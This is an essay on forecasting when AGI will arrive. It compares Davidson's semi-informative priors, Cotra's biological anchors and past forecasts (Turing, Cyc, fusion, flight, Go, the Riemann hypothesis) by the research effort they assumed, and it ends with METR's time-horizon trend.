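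In this framework, AI researchers' decades of failure to deliver the AGI they promised are only weak evidence that it isn't close. If AGI had only a 1 in 300 chance per year to begin with, we should have expected 64 years of failure, and they lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Starting the count earlier makes only a modest difference. Davidson tried a start in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work, and weighted each year by population or economic growth. The millennia before 1956 then amount to only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the 4% falls to about 3%. Someone who thinks the chance is far below that must have expected, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take many centuries.

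### Changing the unit

All of this counts calendar years. Davidson repeated the calculation, this time counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. He set the first-trial probability so that the result would stay the same for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. But AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, judging by published papers, so it went through roughly two and a half times as many 1% increases each year. Its 64 past years therefore count as 160 typical ones, and the next 16 count as 40. The probability is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

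Counting researcher-years raises the estimate because it uses the actual growth rate of AI research, not because AGI is easier than before. Counting calendar years in effect assumes that AI research grows like any other field. The estimate doubles, instead of rising two and a half times, because faster growth also means that more attempts have already failed.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson counted one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute, because Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain on image recognition is about five and a half doublings, and total researcher-years had doubled about once over the same period. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

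| Trial | AGI by 2036, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 8% | 2–15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 15% | 2–25% |

The last central estimate is higher than the average of 7% and 13% because Davidson also gave half the weight to versions that start counting failures only once developers had about as much compute as a brain uses. Those versions ignore most of the failures since 1956. Changing the unit alone raises the estimate from 4% to about 10%.

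He combined the three units, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the same distribution gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and has a median beyond 2100.

### Why percentages and not researcher-years

Counting each researcher-year as one trial would have been simpler. Combined with Laplace's first-trial probability of one half, it raises the chance by 2036 from 20% to 71%, because a growing field does so much of its work in its latest years. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made a similar argument about observers. If the number of observers grows exponentially, a randomly chosen observer should expect the period to end after about one more doubling, which takes less than seven years at 11%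 growth.

A more reasonable first-trial probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a field has a 50% chance of success by the time it has done a million researcher-years of work. If each researcher-year is a trial, the probability of success is 25% by about 330,000 researcher-years and 75% by 3 million. Half of the probability lies within this ninefold range, which a field growing by 11% a year crosses in about 21 years. A forecaster who has no idea how hard AGI is would therefore be fairly confident about which two decades it will arrive in.

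Davidson wanted a distribution that covered many orders of magnitude, so he measured research in percentage increases. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then has the same chance of producing AGI as going from a million to 2 million. He also derived this from Jones's equation for research, in which a 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. If every 1% rise in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so does every 1% increase in research. (A low parallelisation exponent wouldn't matter here, since it would slow AI and the typical field in the same proportion.) The weak point is the assumption about technology, which Davidson supported mainly with his sense that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each successive 1% rise.

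### Objections to the method

Researchers needed time to build on earlier work, so AGI must have been less likely in 1957 than in 1987. The simple version of the framework treats research as a series of separate attempts, which makes the first year the most likely of all. Davidson agreed with this objection and tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25% to isolate the effect of the change. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from early years to later ones.

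This reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent ones remained after 64 years of trying, even Laplace's generous rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036 and all three together less than 1%. Most critics of short timelines think they know of something missing, so they would not accept the calculation's assumption of ignorance.

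A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson's answer to this kind of objection was that we can ignore trials and treat the result as a direct statement about total effort. "A quarter of the probability lies in the first century of research" is a clear claim. The commenter is right, though, that the first-trial probability of 1/300 is a judgement rather than a measurement. Davidson found that it affected the answer more than any other input.

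Davidson thought the same method would not predict the arrival of the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would differ. Alchemists tried for many centuries, hardly anyone is trying now, and we have good reason to give most of the probability to "impossible", whereas human brains show that general intelligence can exist. But he admitted that his judgements might not respond to smaller changes in the goal. A forecaster might well pick 1/300 for AGI and the same number for something a little harder.

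The framework also leaves out everything that AI systems can do. Davidson did this deliberately to get a starting point that other evidence could then shift, and he warned that for some people the excluded evidence would be the most important. The years since 2020 have shown how much the omission matters. Rerunning the calendar version at the end of 2026 would count six years of rapid improvement only as six more failures, bringing the total to 70 and giving a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the remaining ten years.

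Davidson's cautious scenario assumed that by 2036 the price of computing would fall a hundredfold and the largest training run would cost $100 million, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Such a run would use about 2,200 times GPT-3's compute. With compute growing about fourfold a year, developers reached that level around the beginning of 2026, ten years ahead of the scenario. His framework counts each 1% increase in compute as a trial, so the extra trials without AGI make each further 1% less likely to produce it than he estimated in 2021.

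### Brains as a measure of the requirement

If we could estimate roughly how much computation general intelligence takes, we would not have to rely on failures alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that did similar work, and scaled the result up to a whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated about 10^13 operations per second, and expected a supercomputer to match that by 2010 and a $1,000 machine by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used 10^16 operations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He allowed more time for the software and expected human-level AI in 2029.

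Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, but nobody had a program that would turn one into a mind. Hardware with a brain's computing power is of little use without whatever the brain has learned.

Cotra therefore estimated the computing needed for training, with a single human lifetime and the whole of evolution as her two extremes. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the speed of the brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. Cotra's median for the lifetime estimate was higher, at about 10^28 FLOP, because machines seem to learn much less efficiently than children do. She placed estimates for training a neural network comparable to the brain between the two extremes. These depended on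 whether the system had to work for seconds, hours or years before getting feedback on how well it had done.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one distribution. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing her report, she warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well" and asked readers not to share the key graphs widely.

Davidson used these anchors for some of his compute estimates. In one variant, he took 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks, as the least that AGI could need, and evolution's 10^41 FLOP as a likely maximum. He spread 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between them, or 4% for each, and left 20% for requirements above the maximum. By 2020 developers had covered almost three of those orders without success, which raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%. With an upper limit,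 each failure makes success at the next step more likely because fewer possibilities remain, whereas without one, each failure makes it less likely. Much of the disagreement between the two methods is about whether to accept the limit.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2021 essay that forecasting AGI from biology is a trick that never works, and used Moravec as one of his examples. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and they may use computation just as differently. On his view, the compute a task takes depends on what the programmers know, so the number of FLOP needed for AGI drops as people understand more.

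Cotra's model assumed that steady algorithmic progress would lower the requirement, but Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt drop. In 1900 nobody could build an airplane at any price, but by 1920 many people could, and no smooth efficiency trend would have described that change. He also thought Cotra's date was too late, because if the current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

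Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that he valued the report more for setting rough bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. A commenter on Cotra's post had already defended the framework on more technical grounds, arguing that it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can shift the distribution toward higher requirements and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend in data collection. The commenter is right, and this flexibility makes the framework hard to refute. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point, because a forecaster can't enter the date of an insight that nobody has had yet.

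Scott Alexander (2026) looked back at the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that no such break had occurred. Progress had mostly continued to come from larger data centres and steady improvements that researchers could express as multiples of compute. The biggest surprise was that models began to reason at length before answering, around 2024, but he judged even that too small to upset a forecast that spans so many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, however. He had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because current methods worked quickly or because someone replaced them, and so far the first has looked more likely. His argument is hard to score, though, because he did not estimate the effort required.

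The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that the whole model amounted to the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since with enough cheap computing even rerunning evolution becomes affordable. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this model was still useful because it turned them into a date. Nostalgebraist had also pointed out in passing that Cotra based her algorithmic trend largely on one paper about image recognition, which turned out to matter much more than the complaint about cheaper computing.

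### Which part was wrong?

Alexander used John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates Cotra and Davidson had expected with Epoch AI's later estimates. This let him separate an error in the requirement from an error in the growth of effort.

| Growth per year | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

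The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing, which together produced most of the growth in physical compute. They did not account for training runs also getting longer. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the total shortfall, on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She reduced the 68% annual gain implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time to about 30%. This was sensible because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at an AGI that does not yet exist, and AGI might need progress on several separate problems. Yet even 68% would have been much too low. Alexander's explanation is that matching an old image-recognition score was an easy task with few gains left to find, whereas the largest language models still had plenty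 of room to improve.

We can compare this error with an error in the requirement by using Alexander's figure of twelve orders of magnitude for the gap between GPT-3 and AGI. Crossing that gap takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was later than this suggests because she expected growth to slow. A requirement ten times larger adds only 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. She would have had to misjudge the requirement by a factor of about 300,000 for that alone to produce the same ten-year error.

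She had used a very wide distribution for the requirement but single values for some of the growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed this out in 2022 and argued that it made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

The choice of anchors was much debated but had little effect on the forecast. Alexander reports that dropping all of them except a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors had roughly cancelled out. Correcting the growth rates changes it a great deal. Davidson's 2023 successor model, in which AI speeds up AI research, had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox used the same model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Cotra had already moved her own median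 to 2040 in August 2022.

Alexander takes the result for 2030 as a sign that the rest of the model was sound, since it matches what people in the field now expect. This agreement is weak evidence, because other forecasters have seen the same trends and some learned to think about the question from Cotra's report. Nobody can confirm the requirement until someone builds AGI, but progress since 2020 can rule out the lowest values. Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP, the raw figure for one human lifetime, within a couple of years, and at 10.7-fold growth effective compute passed Cotra's adjusted 10^28 around 2025.

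Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that it is also unclear how many of the twelve orders of magnitude developers have covered since 2020. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, they have covered fewer than five at the lowest recent estimate of algorithmic progress and more than nine at Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year. At that faster rate, the rest would take less than two years.

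## Past forecasts and impossibility claims judged by effort

We can't check an estimate of the effort needed to build AGI until someone builds it. Older forecasts are easier to judge, because we often know roughly how much work people later did and what it achieved. Such a forecast can be wrong about how much effort the goal required, how much effort people would put in and how quickly, or whether the assumed method would reach the goal at all. We check each case below for all three errors.

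The method matters because an estimate of effort applies to only one way of doing the job. A balloon will never reach the Moon, however many researcher-years go into improving it. If people put in far more effort than the forecaster allowed and still fail, the forecaster may have underestimated the effort required or the method may have been a dead end, and we can't tell which from the total alone. If people never put in the effort, a missed date doesn't test the estimate.

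### Writing intelligence by hand

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game and estimated the labour needed to program a computer to play it well. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The machine would have to store about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Turing thought engineers would achieve this, so the main problem was writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded.

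Sixty people working for fifty years is 3,000 researcher-years. That is enough only if each person writes 1,000 digits every day of the year, which produces 1.1 × 10^9 digits in total. With 250 working days a year, the job would take eighty people. The estimate also leaves no time for finding mistakes.

Turing's next sentence was "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", and he proposed instead that people write a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educate it. He guessed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a child, but he did not estimate how much work it would take to find such a program. He admitted that his own experiments with one child machine had not really succeeded.

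Learning, the method Turing chose, turned out to be the one that worked. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators spent five minutes talking to a person and to GPT-4.5, which had instructions to act like a human, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early. His storage figure also looks low. GPT-3, an older and weaker model, has 175 billion parameters, which at the usual 16 binary digits each take up 2,800 times as much space as he allowed. It was also trained on probably a thousand times as many words as a child hears. Turing underestimated what learning needed, and his estimate of sixty workers was for the method he turned down.

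In the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study artificial intelligence for two months, which is less than two researcher-years. They wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", such as getting machines to use language or form abstractions. This was too hopeful for one summer, but they didn't estimate the effort that human-level AI needs, although people often mock the proposal as the worst estimate in the history of AI. The group also never put in the planned effort, because the foundation gave them a little over half the money and participants came and went. The best-known program at the meeting was the Logic Theorist, a theorem prover that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had mostly written beforehand.

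### Cyc

The biggest attempt to write intelligence by hand began in 1984, when Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to type in the common sense that people rarely state, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) based their labour estimate in *CYC* on a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They assumed it would have about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and that a worker would encode one paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, that comes to 150 person-years. The researchers planned to encode the first 1% of the articles and half of the underlying common sense themselves, much more slowly, and expected the whole project to take about a decade.

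By 1990 Lenat's group was calling Cyc a "two person-century" effort. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the team had spent one person-century and entered about a million axioms by hand. He had aimed for a million, which he thought would be a critical mass, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading and by machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. That second stage never arrived, and Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total at 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million rules over forty years, without evidence of general intelligence.

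The typing itself went roughly to plan. The first million axioms took about a person-year for every 10,000, and the project as a whole averaged 15,000 per person-year. The staff ended up entering thirty times the intended critical mass. (Lenat warned that such counts mean little, since one general rule about occupations can replace a million specific ones.)

Cyc was also close in size to the project Turing had estimated and rejected. A rule that links three terms from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains about 50 binary digits, so 30 million rules contain about 1.5 × 10^9, somewhat more than Turing's whole program. Cyc took two-thirds of the 3,000 researcher-years he had estimated. Lenat wasn't trying to win the imitation game, so this is not an exact test, but a closer one seems unlikely to be funded.

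The total doesn't rule out that Cyc simply needed 20,000 person-years, but other evidence suggests the method was the problem. If hand-written rules were bringing Cyc closer to learning for itself, thirty times as many should have made some visible difference. Instead, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recounts that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. Language models have also undermined his argument for the method. He argued that a program could not use statistics about words to work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", because it would first have to know something about police and demonstrators. Language models now routinely handle such sentences after training on text, without anyone entering the rules by hand.

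Cyc has defenders, but they mostly argue for a different goal from the 1985 forecast, which was about a system that would go on to learn by itself. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) proposes combining Cyc with language models, because Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. Companies also found narrower uses for it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years' worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a system that helped doctors find suitable patients and flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research partly because it was a closed system. These points may all be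 true, and an inspectable store of facts may be worth 2,000 person-years of work.

Lenat and colleagues deserve credit for writing down in advance what failure of that forecast would look like, which most forecasters don't do. In 1985 an average new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one entry for every ten articles. They also wanted to encode an example of each of about 400 kinds of article, and if that was not within reach after a few years, they would have to rethink the entire project. Lenat later said that he and Mary Shepherd knew from the start that they had little chance of success. That makes the failure easier to excuse than his confidence in 1995, when, after the first person-century of work, he had "very high" hopes for the next ten years.

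### Has anyone tested the fusion estimate?

Cyc got its planned workforce and still missed its goal, but American fusion research never got the money that ERDA's 1976 plan called for. The plan's "aggressive" path to a demonstration plant in 1998 would have cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The actual budget for 1990 was about $170 million in the same dollars, and at that rate it would have taken about ninety years to spend $15 billion.

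The gap then widened. In 1990 a government committee made a second plan, which called for a demonstration plant in 2025 and a budget of $620 million by 1996. According to Dean, Congress provided $244 million in 1996 and $225 million the next year, and told the Department of Energy to concentrate on the science rather than a schedule. It also ordered the closure of the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, the last large facility the country had built on the way to a power plant. ERDA's aggressive path had assumed seven more large facilities after that reactor, including two experimental power reactors and the demonstration plant.

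Federal budgets for magnetic fusion since 1978 total roughly $20 billion before adjusting for inflation. After adjustment, that is somewhat over half of ERDA's figure. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted nearly $10 billion of investment in fusion companies worldwide up to mid-2025, or between $2 and $3 billion in 1978 dollars. Together, these sums are still less than $15 billion in 1978 dollars, and they overstate the effort that went towards the plan's goal. Much of the federal money went to keeping laboratories open for five decades or to plasma physics research that wasn't aimed at building a power plant, and the companies have divided their money among dozens of competing designs.

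The estimate looks worse when spending worldwide is counted. ERDA put the American share of the world's fusion effort at about a third, measured in person-years. If the share never rose above that and costs were similar elsewhere, the world has spent at least one and a half times $15 billion, and no demonstration plant exists. But that money paid for several national programmes, each with its own running costs, while the plan estimated the cost of only one.

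The best evidence on whether $15 billion would have been enough comes from ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. Official estimates of its cost exceed €20 billion, or around $5 billion in 1978 money, and it will not generate electricity. ERDA had allowed $800 million for an experimental power reactor that would. Dividing the work among seven partners has surely made ITER more expensive than a machine built by one country, but that is unlikely to explain all of a sixfold difference. The $15 billion estimate was therefore probably too low, perhaps several times too low. The missed date of 1998 is not further evidence of this, because the program never received the funding that date assumed.

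### Flight

On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft fell into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* published an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The editorial said that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine by "combined and continuous efforts" in one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew 69 days after it was published.

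The editorial's estimate was a joke, but it implied a required amount of work. The writer used an early kind of biological anchor, scaling up the time evolution might need to give a bird wings. Even two people working for a million years would put in two million researcher-years. The Wrights began their work on flight in 1899 while running a bicycle business. They and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, can hardly have put in more than about ten researcher-years by the time they flew, with at most about half a researcher-year of that after the editorial. Nobody has counted the effort of all the experimenters before them, but if it came to 2,000 researcher-years, the estimate would still be a thousand times too high. No change in funding can explain an error of that size. The writer couldn't see that people had already done nearly all the work.

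The forecaster had looked at the project with the most money. Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, while the Wrights spent about $1,000. Funding alone would have made Langley seem the most likely to succeed, and his failure would have suggested that others would fail too. But the Wrights had worked on how to control an aircraft in flight, which Langley had largely neglected in favour of a powerful engine.

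Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, had a proper argument. If every length of a bird doubles, its weight grows eightfold but the area of its wings only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. In 1901 he concluded that a machine able to carry even one person at will would need some new metal or some new force. The geometry is right, but it leads to a milder conclusion. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed. If k is how many times larger the machine is than the bird, and v the speed it needs, then

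$$k^3\propto k^2v^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\propto\sqrt{k}.$$

A machine four times the size of a bird has to fly twice as fast, which takes about twice as much power per kilogram. By 1903 petrol engines could supply it. The Wrights used spruce, muslin, wire and an engine of about 12 horsepower. The engine's crankcase was aluminium, which had been cheap only since the late 1880s but was already known. Newcomb was wrong about what flight required, whatever research budget one assumes. But he named an obstacle that readers could check against the engines of the day, which makes his claim much more useful than a number of years.

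### Go

In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Hut may have misjudged how much work Go required less than how fast the inputs to that work would grow. Training AlphaGo took roughly 10^21 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could do about 10^12 FLOP a second, so that one training run would have taken it thirty years, not counting the experiments that led up to it. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 could have done the run in about three hours. If computing had not improved after 1997, a century might have been a fair guess.

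If fifty people had worked on Go programs at any one time between 1970 and 1997, which is probably a high estimate, they would have spent about 1,350 researcher-years to reach the level of a weak amateur. The paper that introduced AlphaGo had twenty authors, and two years of work by each of them would add only 40 researcher-years. AlphaGo's developers took most of what they needed from earlier work. Rémi Coulom had found a better way to search through possible moves in 2006, other researchers had shown what large neural networks could do with images, and the video game industry had paid for the development of the chips.

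In 2014 Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it might take another ten years for a program to beat a top professional. DeepMind, which Google had just bought, built one that did so less than two years later. Until then, Go programming had been the work of academics and hobbyists, and Coulom's estimate might have been about right if it had been left to them.

We can't give Hut or Coulom credit for this, though, because neither stated what research inputs they expected over time. Almost any missed date looks reasonable if we choose the assumptions afterwards.

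### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the primes follow their average distribution very closely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of this he had found with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians checked the code with several programs, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day.

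Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the forecasting site Metaculus had a date in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of the year. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems.)

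The age of the problem made it look further away than it was. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, most serious mathematicians would never attempt it, because they thought it a waste of their time. If the equivalent of twenty people had worked on it full time since 1859, the total would be about 3,300 researcher-years, which a field of 500 people gets through in less than seven years. But this leaves out most of the effort that mattered. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that the proof draws on far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. It builds partly on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem. Thousands of number theorists did work that went into the proof without ever working on the hypothesis.

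Effort changed faster than the forecasters allowed for. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried the problem and failed, though it found a related result. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. He hasn't disclosed how much computing he used, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much effort went into those six weeks.

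In September, OpenAI's agents settled another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, after 88 hours. It concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Willison quotes OpenAI's count of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for this problem. At public prices for GPT-6 Astra, that much output would cost about $6.5 million.

At $150,000 a year for a mathematician, the money would pay for about 43 researcher-years. But the 130 billion tokens are roughly 100 billion words, and someone who thinks in words at 100 a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 12 million words a year. At that rate, 100 billion words would take about 8,000 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200, and I see no principled way to choose between them.

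The forecast dates for the Riemann hypothesis may have been wrong because AI effort rose sharply, or because the problem was closer to being solved than anyone thought. A rival draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo could help to separate these explanations. He has written more than 900 pages towards a proof without using AI, and had shared the work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it has problems and is far from ready. If he can repair it, one person was already close to a proof in 2026, and a forecast of 2050 would have been far too late even without AI. If he can't, the rise in AI effort becomes the more likely explanation.

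Some doubters had made a narrower claim. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might soon be overcome. His answer was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, and the proof sixteen months later doesn't refute it.

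The requirement also depends on what counts as success. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Clay Institute is withholding its prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The hypothesis is proved, but forecasts of when people would understand why it is true can't yet be judged.

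### P versus NP

P versus NP, another famous problem, is still open, and two experts disagree about how far away a solution is. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no, written P ≠ NP. After a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November 2026 that he felt in his bones that a proof "is not far". Lance Fortnow, who also believes that P ≠ NP, wrote in December that he saw no good approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

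Neither of them gives an amount of effort, but Fortnow's last phrase indicates that he isn't counting on a shortage of researchers or computers. If the effort that AI systems put into mathematics grew tenfold a year, a proof that required a thousand times more effort would arrive only three years later. Growth like that can't last for decades, but even five years of it would multiply the effort by 100,000. Someone who expects no proof for a lifetime must think that the required effort is astronomical, that growth will soon stop, or that nobody has a method that leads to a proof. Fortnow's remark about approaches suggests the last of these.

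Some mathematical results support him. Since the 1970s, theorists have proved that several broad families of techniques cannot settle the question, in one case assuming that secure cryptography exists. Aaronson proved one of these results with Avi Wigderson. More effort within those families would be wasted, as more typing was at Cyc. But the results don't cover techniques that nobody has thought of, and a machine that tries millions of ideas might find one. Aaronson is optimistic because of what AI has recently done on neighbouring problems. That is evidence about how quickly new methods turn up, but only indirect evidence about this problem.

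Bettors moved sharply towards Aaronson's side. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets put the chance of resolving P versus NP before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. He called the jump an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low. Bettors learned about AI's abilities from the Riemann proof but hardly anything about how hard P versus NP is, so most of the jump must reflect a new view of the input path or of how fast AI finds methods.

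### Excuses and famous errors

When a forecast is stated in effort, a missed date can be excused if other people failed to supply that effort. This excuse applies to ERDA's plan because ERDA published its funding levels in advance, and anyone can compare them with the budgets. The plan's apparent underestimate of construction costs still counts against it, because that is an error in the effort required. The excuse doesn't apply to Cyc, whose staff did more than thirteen times the planned 150 person-years of work.

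The excuse is also easy to abuse. A forecaster who asks for more money than anyone will provide can never be proved wrong, and a team that has spent its estimate can always announce a larger one. Intermediate targets make both harder, because they let outsiders judge part of an estimate after part of the money has been spent. ERDA scheduled formal assessments of its reactor designs for 1979, 1982 and 1985, each with a rating of good, fair or poor, and the Cyc team used the number of new entries per article.

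None of these cases shows how often experts are too pessimistic or too optimistic, because people remember them for being wrong. Suppose experts make 100 claims that something is impossible or very far off, and 90 are right. If later writers retell eight of the ten wrong claims and two of the 90 right ones, 80% of the famous claims are wrong, although only 10% of all the claims were. Correct dismissals, such as physicists' rejection of perpetual motion machines, rarely become anecdotes. The 1903 editorial is famous because the Wrights flew within ten weeks. If they had flown in 1930, it would probably be forgotten, although its estimate would have been nearly as bad.

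People also remember optimistic forecasts selectively. Cyc and the Dartmouth summer project make good stories because they promised so much, while projects that took about as long as their managers expected attract little attention.

Timing distorts the record of forecasts even when no one is choosing which ones to retell. A forecast that something will take a century can be proven wrong in any year before then, but it can't be proven right until the century is over. Of the hundred-year forecasts made in 1997, every one settled so far has failed, because the correct ones will stay open until 2097.

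## AI timelines when research inputs speed up or slow down

Most AI forecasts extrapolate a trend by date. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

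A time horizon measures what an AI system can do, in units of human working time. Because of that unit, it is easy to mistake for a measure of research effort, but it doesn't show how much work went into building the system or how much more the next doubling needs.

### Latest values

To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

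In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. The company that made the record-holding model released its next model two and a half months after that one, and it scored about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March her forecast already felt much too conservative.

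*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months. On the old trend, models would have reached one-week tasks around the summer of 2027.

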